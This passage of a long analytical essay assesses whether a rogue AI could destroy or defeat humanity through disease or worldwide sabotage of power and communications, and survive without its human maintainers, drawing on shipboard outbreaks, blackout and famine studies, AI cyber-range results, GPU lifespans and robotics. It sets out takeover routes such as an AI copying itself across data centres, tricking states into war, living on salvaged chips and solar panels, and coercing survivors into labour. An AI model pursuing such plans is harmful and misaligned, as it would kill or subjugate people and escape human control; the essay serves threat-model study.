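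These low death tolls reveal little about a deadlier disease. The average age on the *Roosevelt* was 27, and everyone had met the Navy's health standards for sea duty. *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* compares the ship with the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship on which the same virus killed 13 of 712 infected people. The *Roosevelt* also had help from the naval hospital in Guam. *U.S. Navy's Response to a Shipboard Coronavirus Outbreak* says more sailors might have died without it, because the outbreak would quickly have exhausted the ship's own medical resources. After a worldwide attack, there might be no working hospital ashore.

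Youth does not protect people from every disease either. In August 1918, influenza broke out on the New Zealand troop ship *Tahiti* as it left Sierra Leone for England. The average age aboard was 26.7, almost the same as on the *Roosevelt*.

| Ship | Year | People aboard | Infected | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Theodore Roosevelt* | 2020 | 4,779 | 1,271 confirmed | 1 |
| *Charles de Gaulle* | 2020 | 1,767 | 1,148 | 0 |
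| *Diamond Princess* | 2020 | About 3,700 | 712 | 13 |
| *Tahiti* | 1918 | 1,217 | Over 1,000 | 77 |

About 6% of the people on the *Tahiti* died, roughly 300 times the *Roosevelt*'s death rate. The military commander estimated that 800 were sick on the worst day. Summers, Wilson and colleagues (2010), in *Mortality Risk Factors for Pandemic Influenza on New Zealand Troop Ship, 1918*, found that illness had disabled many of the medical staff when the ship most needed them. The *Tahiti* was carrying nearly twice as many people as it was fitted out for, and Summers and colleagues think its outbreak was probably a worst case. But the battleship HMS *Africa* lost 6.6% of its crew to influenza after taking on coal at the same port, according to *Seroepidemiologic Investigation of a COVID-19 Outbreak Aboard a U.S. Navy Ship* (2022).

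Even so, more than nine in ten people on the *Tahiti* survived, and the ship reached England. If everyone on an Ohio-class submarine caught a disease that killed 99% of those infected, one or two people would be left, too few to run the boat. A closed site would have to keep such a disease out completely, because it could not function after even one outbreak.

### Keeping people alive and keeping a government

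A site that stayed free of infection could keep its occupants alive, preserve a lawful chain of command, or act against the attacker.

Keeping people alive is the easiest task, but these sites would add few survivors unless millions of people reached shelters like Switzerland's in time. All the crews of the Ohio-class submarines together would equal less than 1% of Iceland's population. Beckstead also points out that the people inside might not include a suitable mix of men and women to repopulate the world. One of the main American bunkers began as an all-male site, and submarine crews were all male for a long time. People in these sites would probably need to join other survivors to continue their line.

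Lawful command would be a more distinctive contribution. If a president, minister or general survived with recognised authority, soldiers and officials would know whose orders to follow, and separate armed groups would be less likely to fight one another. The E-4B's official role includes coordinating civil authorities as well as military forces. But if 99.99% of Americans had died, a president in the air would govern about 34,000 people, most of whom might have no way to hear the orders. Survivors in other countries would have no duty to obey the president.

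Beckstead thinks the most promising feature of a refuge is that its people are already together and organised. After a terrible pandemic, scattered survivors might struggle to coordinate, whereas people in a refuge would have food, tools and useful skills in one place. People in a bunker or on a warship would have these too, as well as a commander.

He nevertheless expects refuges to help little against a hostile AI. He classes "runaway AI" with alien invasion as an "overkill" catastrophe, because a force that powerful could probably destroy any survivors easily. This reasoning fits the AI in *AI 2027*, which has robots all over the world when it strikes. It is much less convincing for an AI that has almost no physical power apart from the attack itself. Such an AI would need another way to defeat an armed crew, which Beckstead does not specify. Yudkowsky's answer would presumably be the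 new manufacturing technology in *AGI Ruin*, which nobody has built.

### Whom could they strike?

To act against the attacker, survivors would have to work out that somebody had attacked them, that the attacker was an AI, which AI it was and where it was running. They could learn little of this from a disease. A submarine crew might know only that messages from home had become confused and then stopped. Survivors would also need a way to stop the AI.

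People who have trained for years to fight a rival state would probably suspect that state first. In Clymer's story, the AI exploits this kind of suspicion by tricking the United States and China into war. If survivors retaliated against the wrong country, they would kill people who might have helped them and perhaps leave the AI unharmed.

Even an intact government might find the situation hard to interpret. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players had to work out what the attack meant for national security, discuss possible responses and recommend one to the president. Unlike them, the officers of an isolated submarine would have no other officials to argue with and no government to carry out their decisions.

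Nuclear deterrence was designed for an easier case, in which the attacker is a state. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Strategic Deterrence* describes the aim of deterrence as dissuading adversaries from launching a nuclear attack. Missiles hidden at sea can survive a first strike, so an enemy has to expect retaliation. This can deter a state because it has cities, territory and leaders it wants to keep, and it knows that its victim can find them.

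A single attack might do much less damage to an AI. Vox notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and that a rogue AI could quickly copy itself to other servers it had access to. If it were running in 20 places, and survivors had an independent 90% chance of finding and disabling each one, they would have only about a 12% chance of disabling all 20. The data centres might also be in several countries, including the survivors' own, and near power supplies they needed.

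Copies don't make an AI invulnerable, though. A very capable system might need so much computing power that only a limited number of places could run it. Losing most of those places could cripple it even if one copy survived, particularly if the people who could repair the damage were dead. Retaliation against the wrong country might also harm the AI by destroying factories and power stations it had hoped to use. An AI that was unsure how survivors would react might therefore still be cautious. Deterrence would be weakest if the AI were confident that nobody would ever identify it, or did not care whether it survived.

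There are possible responses besides missiles. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three emergency measures against an AI that has spread worldwide: disabling electronics with an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, shutting down the global internet, and using specialised AI tools against the rogue system. According to a press summary, Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none was reliable and all risked severe damage to everyone else. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

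Survivors would find any of these measures harder to carry out than a functioning government would, although some would do them less harm. Shutting down the internet would be a disaster for today's economy, but it might barely affect a few thousand people with no economy left. An electromagnetic pulse would be a worse option, since it could destroy the radios and generators keeping them alive.

The crew of a submarine or bunker could probably do more good by sharing what they knew. If they found strong evidence that an AI was responsible, they could warn any country that had closed its borders in time. Its government would have engineers who could disconnect computers on its territory and investigators who could look for the rest. The crew would first have to convince the government that their message was genuine, which might be difficult if the AI could imitate military officers.

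### Shelters built for disease

Some people have proposed civilian shelters designed specifically for biological catastrophes. *Help us make civilizational refuges happen* suggests that scientists could use them to develop medical treatments in relative safety, while other refuges could preserve people, information and materials for rebuilding civilisation. Another aim is to preserve humane values. A laboratory that kept working during the epidemic would help resistance most directly, because a treatment could let other survivors leave isolation.

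Private shelters already exist on a small scale. Beckstead reports that the American firm Radius Engineering had built 1,100 by 2010 and estimated that 10,000 people had access to them. Another company, Vivos, had received about 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned places by late 2012. Both sets of figures come from the sellers. A shelter also helps only people who reach it before they are infected.

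A permanent bunker could cost about $400 million, according to one informal calculation. More recent designs are much simpler. Fans push filtered air into a plastic enclosure inside a building, which keeps the pressure slightly higher inside, so air leaks out through any gaps instead of in. The materials are cheap and easy to buy, but occupants would still need food, water and a safe way to deal with waste. These enclosures were designed mainly to protect against terrorists and laboratory accidents, rather than an intelligent attacker that kept pursuing survivors.

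Open Philanthropy's *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery* expresses little enthusiasm for funding more shelters. It draws on Beckstead's work and makes much the same argument, so it isn't an independent opinion. It argues that shelters seem fairly likely to help save the species only in an engineered pandemic, and that there are better ways to confront that threat. *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated*, a forum essay, goes further and argues that biological risks are extremely unlikely to cause human extinction.

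A shelter could help resistance by protecting people with rare skills, such as vaccine researchers or engineers who understood the AI's computers, even if humanity's survival didn't depend on it. But $400 million would also buy most of the respirator stockpile that Snyder-Beattie proposes for essential workers. Those workers would include far more scientists, engineers and soldiers than any bunker could hold.

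## Who would survive a worldwide loss of power and communications?

Power stations need people to run them, so an epidemic that killed or frightened away enough workers would eventually cause a blackout. An attacker could also cause one directly by sabotaging power and communications. Nearly everyone would still be alive and healthy on the first day, but how many survived the year would depend on how long the outage lasted and how much people relied on machines for food and water.

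### From a power cut to a famine

A blackout kills some people within hours. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* lists fires and failed medical equipment among the direct health effects, and disrupted healthcare among the indirect ones. Hospital generators run only as long as their fuel lasts, and filling stations need electricity to pump more.

Water becomes a problem within days. Most towns use electric pumps to supply drinking water and take away sewage, so once stored water runs out, people drink whatever water they can find and some of them fall ill. Lorries stop when they run out of fuel, so shops empty and pharmacies can't restock medicines. Farming suffers last. Factories stop making fertiliser and pesticides, refineries stop making diesel, and the next harvest shrinks.

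People live on stored supplies during a short blackout, so deaths stay low at first and climb steeply later. The Washington Examiner's *Warning* estimates that a one-day blackout in the United States would kill 574 people and a year-long one more than 200 million. The second estimate is nearly a thousand times the roughly 210,000 deaths that 574 a day would add up to over a year. It may be far too high, but it is reasonable to expect deaths to rise much faster than the length of the outage.

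### Farming without industry

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much food the world could grow after a global grid failure. It covers wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which together supply 57% of the calories people eat and 61% of the protein.

They divided the world's farmland into a grid of cells, each about nine kilometres across at the equator. For each cell they collected the yield around 2010, the local climate and soil, and the use of nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. For each crop, they then fitted an equation of this form:

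ln(expected yield) = b₀ + b₁ × nitrogen + b₂ × pesticides + b₃ × irrigation + b₄ × machinery + terms for climate and soil

The data determine the values of b. Because the left side is a logarithm, losing an input multiplies the yield by some fraction instead of subtracting a fixed amount. If losing irrigation left 75% of a harvest and losing machinery left 80%, losing both would leave 60%. To predict yields after the catastrophe, Moersdorf and colleagues reduced the inputs and left climate and soil unchanged.

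The model has two phases. In the first year, electric irrigation pumps stop, but farmers can still drive tractors, because the world's diesel stocks slightly exceed what farming uses in a year. Only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticide remains. People slaughter most of their livestock for food, so there is less manure. From the second year, farmers have no fuel, artificial fertiliser or pesticides. Cattle pull the ploughs and supply the only manure.

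| Crop | Loss in the first year | Loss after stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Soybeans do well at first because they take nitrogen from the air. They do worse later because they depend more on machinery than on any other input in the model.

Yield losses also vary by region. North America and Oceania lose about 30% in the first year and 48% in later years, while Europe and South America lose about 25% and then 44%. Losses change little over time in Asia, where they average about 32%, and in Africa, where they average about 26%. In some heavily industrialised farming areas, including parts of Central Europe, the loss reaches 75%.

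A farmer who ploughs with oxen and buys little fertiliser loses less when tractors and fertiliser disappear. Such farmers also know how to work without machines and often save their own seed. But their yields are usually low already, and a country with many small farms may still depend on imported grain. Africa's advantage is also less certain than it looks from the average, because Moersdorf and colleagues discarded many African grid cells with missing data, and their model fits poorly where yields are very low.

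The model compares farms in different places rather than following farms as they lose their supplies, so its results can mislead. In the model, rice yields rise by more than 10% without pesticides. This result surprised Moersdorf and colleagues, who suspect problems with the data. They think their overall estimates are too optimistic because they had to leave out seed supplies, farmers' skills and the health of draft animals. Specialist companies produce the hybrid seed used for most maize, for example. An earlier estimate, from a literature review, put the global loss at 60%.

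If the number of people the world could feed fell in proportion to its harvest, a 48% loss would leave enough food for 4.3 billion of today's 8.3 billion people, and a 60% loss enough for 3.3 billion. Even a 75% loss in every region would leave enough for about 2 billion. The true numbers could be higher, because people could eat much of the maize and soy they now feed to animals.

The number of survivors could also be much lower if food can't reach the people who need it. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that some transport keeps working. Without it, a city could starve while grain rotted a few hundred kilometres away. The world's food reserves would last only four to seven months even with perfect distribution. The researchers also warn that governments might ban exports to protect their own people. This would cause hunger in importing countries even if the world had enough food.

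### The claim that 90% of Americans would die

A much higher death toll has circulated in American politics for years, usually in warnings about an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. Peter Pry, who campaigned for the United States to protect its grid, told Congress that such an attack or a severe solar storm could kill "up to 9 of 10 Americans" through starvation, disease and the collapse of society. According to Power Magazine, the former CIA director James Woolsey told senators that one estimate had two-thirds of people dying within a year or so and another had 90%. He attributed both estimates to a 2008 report by a congressional commission on electromagnetic pulses.

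Nobody seems to have published a calculation behind the nine-tenths estimate. *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019), a review in an academic journal, found no published model and could not confirm a primary source. In the testimony it examined, the commission's chairman shared the concern but gave no estimate of deaths. Elsewhere he has said, more vaguely, that a year-long blackout could "kill millions, perhaps prove fatal to most Americans". A George Mason University web page (2016) attributed the estimate only to "experts".

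The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* notes that the United States had 50 million people in 1882, when New York City got its first electric grid. That is 85% fewer than today's 330 million, which implies that a country without electricity can't support many more than 50 million. But the United States was still settling new farmland and exporting grain in 1882, so it could have fed more people than it had. On the other hand, most Americans then lived in the countryside, and they had horses, hand tools and long practice at using them. Americans today would have to relearn those skills while short of food.

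Lower harvests alone could not kill nine in ten Americans. In Moersdorf and colleagues' model, North American yields fall by about half, and much of the American maize crop does not feed people directly. For 90% to die, deliveries, clean water and public order would also have to fail across most of the country for most of a year. That is conceivable, but those who repeat the 90% figure have not shown that it would happen.

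Critics have called the estimate of nearly 300 million deaths too high, and one of them, Gault, ridiculed it as vastly overstated. In reply, The National Interest's *The Threat of EMP Attack is Very Real* argues that a threat that could kill tens of millions of people is not imaginary. This is a fair reason to protect the grid, but it doesn't support the higher estimate.

The claim also assumes that the power stays off. *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* compares three studies of the lasting damage from a nuclear pulse. The 1991 study predicted little damage, and the 2010 study predicted that the whole American grid would collapse. The 2017 study, by an organisation funded by the electricity industry, again predicted little damage. According to the review, these results are incompatible, and people tend to choose between them based on which institution they trust.

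Even if the 90% figure is right, 33 million Americans would survive, slightly more than the combined population of Australia, New Zealand and Iceland.

### A thin global outage and a deep regional one

On 19 July 2024, a faulty software update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The disruption was much wider than that percentage suggests, because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. CRN's *CrowdStrike CEO Kurtz* describes problems in air travel, business and health care. Delta, the hardest-hit airline, cancelled thousands of flights and took nearly a week to return to normal. CBS News' *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online* cites an estimate of more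 than $5 billion in losses for Fortune 500 companies.

Many systems were running again within hours. Ten days after the update, about 99% of the computers that used CrowdStrike's software were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers, published repair instructions online and shared information with Google and Amazon. This work relied on computers that had not crashed, and on electricity and phone networks that the update had barely affected.

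The Iberian blackout was much deeper but covered only two countries. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe for more than 20 years. A panel of 49 experts investigated for ten months and concluded that many technical factors combined to cause it. Part of south-west France had a very brief disturbance, but the rest of Europe's grid ran almost normally.

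Ten minutes after the failure, the link with France brought power back to the first part of the Spanish network, according to Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator. Portugal restarted two of its own power stations that afternoon, and a line from Spain then sped up its recovery. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored shortly after midnight and Spain's at about four in the morning, Modern Power Systems reports. By seven, Red Eléctrica had restored 99.95% of demand.

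Hospitals kept working on generators during the 2025 Iberian blackout, according to DW (2025). *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* cites eight reported deaths but estimates that about 167 more people than expected died in Spain over the following two days, with a range of 28 to 300. Women over 85 were especially affected, and there was no clear excess in Portugal. The central estimate amounts to about one death per 300,000 people in Spain, mostly among those who were already frail.

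A worldwide blackout would be harder to repair because no country could borrow power from a working neighbour. ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), by the EU's agency for energy regulators, credits the recovery partly to connections with France and Morocco, but also mentions hydroelectric plants. Two power stations in Portugal restarted without outside electricity, so engineers could rebuild a grid from within, though more slowly, if the equipment still worked and they could coordinate. Both outages were accidents, so neither shows how repair crews would fare against an attacker who kept interfering.

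### What AI systems have done on simulated networks

AI systems became much better at breaking into computer networks during 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures this with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to take over. In May, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete two of these ranges. It took over a simulated company network in six of ten attempts and completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten. Industrial control systems run physical equipment in places such as factories and power stations.

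AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI said there is no evidence that this acceleration will slow down, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

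The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the simulated network had no human defenders or real users, and a mistake in the test's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The models also had to gain control of only one part of one company's network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

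However, Haigh also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, and AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", so a future AI might be able to break into power companies. The need for secrecy would make a covert strike harder, though. The ranges AISI used in April did not penalize a model for setting off alarms, whereas an AI preparing a worldwide strike would have to stay hidden in a very large number of networks until it had access to enough of them.

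*An assessment of threats to the American power grid* quotes an industry official who says that about 1,900 organisations make up the main American electricity system. If an AI had an independent 99% chance of disabling each one, it would miss about 19. But the attempts would not be independent, because many companies use the same software, as the CrowdStrike failure showed, and trouble in one part of a grid can bring down the rest, as it did in Spain. So the AI might be able to cause a national blackout without breaking into every company. To make the blackout last, it would also have to stop engineers from restarting the parts that still worked. An attacker that can get into a network may not be able to do this, let alone in every country at once.

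### Extinction, collapse or a temporary loss of coordination

Sabotage alone is very unlikely to cause extinction. Hundreds of millions of people already live without electricity at home, though many of them depend on trade or aid. If the claim that 90% of people would die were true of the whole world, 830 million would survive, many of them in places that can grow food without industry.

Collapse is a more realistic danger. If power and transport failed worldwide for a year or more, billions of people might die, and large cities could not function. Permanent collapse seems less likely, because the survivors would include engineers and would have books, tools and a great deal of idle equipment. Moersdorf and colleagues also think people could use the first year, while farmers still had fuel, to make carts and tools and learn older farming methods. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a recovered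 civilisation need not have today's institutions or technologies.

An AI could try to prevent recovery by attacking again whenever engineers restored the power. That would be a long campaign rather than a single strike, and it would give people time to adapt. They could disconnect computers and run some equipment by hand, which is slow but harder for a distant program to disrupt. The AI would also cut off its own electricity unless it had a separate supply.

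Sabotage would be more dangerous if combined with a disease, although hunger might then matter less. If an epidemic had already killed 90% of people, the world's food reserves could feed the survivors for three to six years, provided the food kept that long. The blackout would mainly stop them from finding one another, making medicines and learning what had happened.

On present evidence, sabotage would most likely cause a temporary loss of coordination. The blackout in Spain and Portugal disrupted coordination for less than a day, but a much wider attack that did physical damage could disrupt it for weeks or longer. Such an attack might kill few people directly, but an attacker with another plan ready might need governments to be out of contact for only a few days.

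## Could an AI outlast the people who maintain it?

AI Impacts argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself too, because it depends on people for electricity and spare parts. The chips in its data centres would also need replacing after about five to seven years.

The strength of the objection depends on how soon the AI would fail without human maintenance. It would be far more likely to solve the problem in twenty years than in two weeks.

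### Power, repairs and new chips

Electricity would probably fail first. Automatic equipment balances a grid from second to second, but people deliver fuel, restart power stations and mend lines after storms. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), data centres and power grids depend on skilled maintenance every day. Nobody has tested how long a national grid would run unattended, so claims that it would collapse within days or last for weeks are guesses. Spain and Portugal lost their whole grid in 2025 even though every control room was staffed. But most demand for electricity would disappear along with the people. If an AI could disconnect everything except its own data centres, the fuel already at power stations would last longer, and dams and solar farms need no fuel deliveries.

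If the power stayed on, broken hardware would be the next problem. Most AI models run on graphics processing units, or GPUs. While training its Llama 3 models, Meta had 466 failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. *AIReSim* (2026) reports that 78% of them were due to hardware. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes.

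These figures overstate how fragile an AI would be. In training, thousands of chips work together so closely that one fault can stop the whole job. An AI that only had to keep running could use many small groups of chips and do without the ones that failed. Software can also restart interrupted work without help. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips where the average restart time fell from two and a half hours to about ten minutes within five months. Repairs still depended mainly on when an outside company could service the broken machines.

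For an abandoned AI, the number of machines that fail and stay broken matters more. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM found hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and that many failures needed repair by the vendor. The first two rows below show how much hardware would still work if those rates continued and nobody repaired anything. The last row shows how many GPUs survived in the coolest part of Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019.

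| | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% fail each month | 78% | 48% | 23% |
| 5% fail each month | 54% | 16% | 2% |
| Best-cooled GPUs in Titan | – | Over 95% | From over 60% to over 90%, depending on position |

The rows differ so much partly because they measure different things. IBM's rates include faults that a technician could fix, while the Titan figures follow individual GPUs in a building with staff and working cooling. Hardware in an abandoned data centre would probably fail more often than Titan's GPUs, but it could fail less often than in the IBM rows if robots managed the simpler repairs.

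The Titan figures come from Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, which replies to a popular claim that GPUs wear out much faster. Shilov, a writer for Tom's Hardware, had reported an expected life of one to three years, citing an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke traced this to an anonymous investor's post, which quoted what was probably a paid interview. He also found public statements that suggest longer lives. Google has said that some of its own AI chips were still running at full load after eight years. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020.

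Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that companies often replace working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity. An AI with no competitors could keep its chips until they broke, and run them more gently to make them last. The estimate of five to seven years looks reasonable for an ordinary chip under heavy use, but some chips could last longer.

Making new chips would be much harder than looking after old ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly every leading AI chip, according to Stark Insider (2026), and much of what its engineers know has never been written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, technology journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which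 measures the capabilities of AI systems, replies that future AIs may already have the engineers' unwritten knowledge, because companies can make money by automating their work. She adds that the AIs might also learn well enough to recover it by trial and error.

AI Impacts accepts that an AI might work out for itself how to do everything its maintainers do, but argues that it could not be confident in its methods without trying them. Dexterous robots would not be enough, since most people are dexterous and still can't make a chip. If the AI acted before testing every step, its survival would depend on skills it had never used.

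### Living on what people left behind

An AI might not need today's data centres, or any newly made chips for a long time. Suppose an AI as capable as a brilliant scientist could run on a single chip, and had a solar panel and two robots it controlled remotely. If everyone died, the robots could collect more chips and panels from nearby buildings, and each extra chip could run another copy of the AI. Solar panels usually last 25 to 30 years. Many home solar systems switch off when the grid fails, but a competent electrical engineer could rewire them, so the AI presumably could too.

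This reply is the most serious challenge to the objection because, under it, an AI would need only two robots and a few solar panels. If the reply is right, an AI could strike long before it had its own industry.

Whether an AI could outlast the people who maintain it depends mainly on how much computing power it needs. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimates that Meta's data centre in Ohio has computing power equivalent to 536,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and uses 471 megawatts to run its equipment, or almost 0.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A home solar system might average about one kilowatt over a day and night, so each roof could power roughly one H100-equivalent. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, hides on 2,000 processors. If each used as much power as an H100, Sable would need about 1,800 roofs, plus batteries for the night. The 10,000 chips in Clymer's story would need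 nearly 9,000 roofs, and the whole Ohio site would need more than 470,000.

Two robots could not wire up 1,800 houses before the grid failed, but they might not need to if the AI could run on a few chips for a while and expand again later. A smaller AI would probably be slower or less capable, just when it had the hardest problems to solve. Nobody knows whether an AI able to defeat humanity could run on so few chips. Today's most capable systems run in large data centres, although software improvements keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of performance.

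An AI with modest needs would not run out of chips soon. Suppose it needed the equivalent of 1,000 H100s and had the Ohio site's entire stock. If 5% of the remaining chips failed every month, it would have enough for about ten years, or about 26 years if 2% failed. Old chips may fail faster, but spare chips that are switched off should last longer than these rates suggest. Such an AI would therefore run short of electricity and working robots well before it ran short of chips.

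Human survivors would be another danger. An AI running on salvaged equipment would depend on solar panels, cables and a few machines in the open, all of which people could break without understanding computers.

### Could a few robots build many?

The AI would need far more than two robots to rebuild an industry. In the optimistic version of the salvage argument, the two build a crude third robot from car parts and other scrap, and their number then keeps doubling. Critics reply that each new robot would be less reliable and less precise than the one before, while the original pair would wear out from the work.

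How large the robot population can grow depends heavily on the size of this loss. Suppose each robot makes two copies before it breaks, but every generation makes only 90% as many copies per robot as the last. Starting from one robot, the population peaks at 14 in the seventh generation and then shrinks. If the loss is only 1% per generation, the population can pass 30 billion before it starts to fall, so the robots would run out of scrap long before declining precision stopped their growth.

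An AI could avoid this loss of precision by salvaging motors and bearings, which stay as precise as the factory made them. Modern industry also began only because human toolmakers learned to make precise machines with less precise ones. But they had millions of skilled workers and centuries to correct their mistakes. An AI with two robots might not survive a single bad fall by one of them. Starting with a thousand capable robots would make accidents matter far less, but they would be harder to acquire unnoticed.

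The AI might also design a simpler chip industry. People have optimised theirs for cost, so they use complicated machines that print chips quickly. Simpler machines can draw fine patterns with a beam of electrons, but they are far too slow for mass production. An AI that didn't have to sell chips could build huge numbers of these machines and accept slower production. This makes the task look less impossible, but the AI would still need pure materials, clean factories and reliable power, and nobody has built a chip industry that way.

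### What robots could do in 2026

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, assessed robots on 14 tasks, using evidence from companies, researchers and commercial deployments. It counted only robots that worked without human control. Robots did well at moving from place to place and at working in places designed for them. In warehouses, they picked up objects of many shapes with more than 99% reliability, and thousands of self-driving trucks worked in remote mines.

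Robots were much worse at the kind of work that repairs require. No robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer. In the best demonstration of flat-pack furniture assembly, a robot positioned one type of plank while a person drove all the screws. The Chinese battery maker CATL claimed that its humanoid robots plugged flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability, but this was one task in one kind of factory. Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places without extensive retraining.

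Even the successful robots needed human help. One of Amazon's warehouse arms called a person when it couldn't handle an item, and an employee had to move a commercial container-unloading robot to the right place. The best four-legged robots ran for only about two hours on a battery.

Robots living on salvage would have to work in cluttered buildings not designed for them, so housework is a useful comparison. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that robots succeed at only 12% of household tasks. According to eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, the figure comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark based on 1,000 everyday activities. BEHAVIOR-1K is a simulation, so it doesn't show how often robots would succeed in real homes. On an easier simulated test of handling objects, the best method succeeded 89.4% of the time.

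Meta has been testing robots in data centres, which an AI would need to maintain. A pair of two-armed robots has practised changing network cables at its Iowa data centre since June 2025. In August 2026, they were still slower than human technicians and worked under supervision, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on WIRED's reporting. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots can't do the dense cabling that one of Nvidia's newest systems requires. Some of its inventory robots struggle at corners and can't tell a red warning light from a green one. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, said the industry had produced "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution".

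An AI data centre usually has only 15 to 300 workers on site, according to an analysis cited in Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs*. A small team of robots might replace them if the technology worked. But those workers rely on a vast number of other people who make spare parts, mine metals and keep the grid running. Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people, though nobody has done a careful count.

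Construction is partly automated. At a solar farm in Louisiana that will help power Meta's Hyperion data centre, ten 72-ton robots drive nearly 1,000 steel piles a day, according to eWeek's *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots*. The robots do one repetitive job inside marked-off areas, and Hyperion's construction as a whole is expected to employ 7,500 people. Chip factories also automate much of their routine work, but Lee points out that people still have to fix the machines.

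### How far away is industrial independence?

Industrial independence is an AI's ability to power, repair and replace its hardware without human labour. Cotra calls an AI population "self-sufficient" if it could also go on copying itself indefinitely after everyone died. In January 2026, she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI might become self-sufficient within five years and was more likely than not to do so within ten. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it will never happen.

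Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly software. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, so a much better AI might suddenly make existing machines useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. Human hands have a fine sense of touch, and human bodies can work for decades and heal small injuries, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. He also expects most robots to stay specialised, with people doing the last 1% of each job.

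The available evidence supports Lee about the present but is less informative about the future. A superintelligence might control a clumsy robot very well, but intelligence alone could not stop the robot's motor from wearing out. Cotra adds that an AI could bypass ordinary robots by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves, somewhat like bacteria. Such machines, like the technology in *AGI Ruin*, would solve the whole problem at once, but neither has been built.

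### Making the survivors work

An AI could instead keep some people alive to maintain it. Cotra and Lee discuss a version in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and the AI tells them exactly what to do, so they would need no special training. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, if people would put up with it.

If an AI needed only a thousand workers, it might find enough people who were willing or could be forced to help. Lee thinks a society run this way would need far more, perhaps tens of millions, because places such as mines in Chile need workers on site. AI Impacts also argues that winning the cooperation of experts spread across the world would be much harder than persuading a small, chosen group.

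A very deadly strike would also kill the workers the AI needed. If a chipmaker had 80,000 employees and an epidemic killed 99.99% of people at random, about eight employees would survive, and none of them might know how to repair a particular machine. The AI could try to protect selected workers in advance, but this would require more preparation and give more people a reason to ask questions. In the stories by Clymer and by Yudkowsky and Soares, the AI leaves many people alive to work until robots can replace them. An AI that did this would have to keep its workforce from rebelling, perhaps for years, and its first strike would not have caused extinction.

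### Strike early or wait

If none of these shortcuts works, an AI that wants to kill everyone and survive must first build a robotic infrastructure that can run without people. It might use human allies to take control of one country and build there, but the robot economy would eventually need mines, power stations, chip factories and enough data centres to survive retaliation. Hiding all of that would be very difficult, and other countries could attack it before it was finished.

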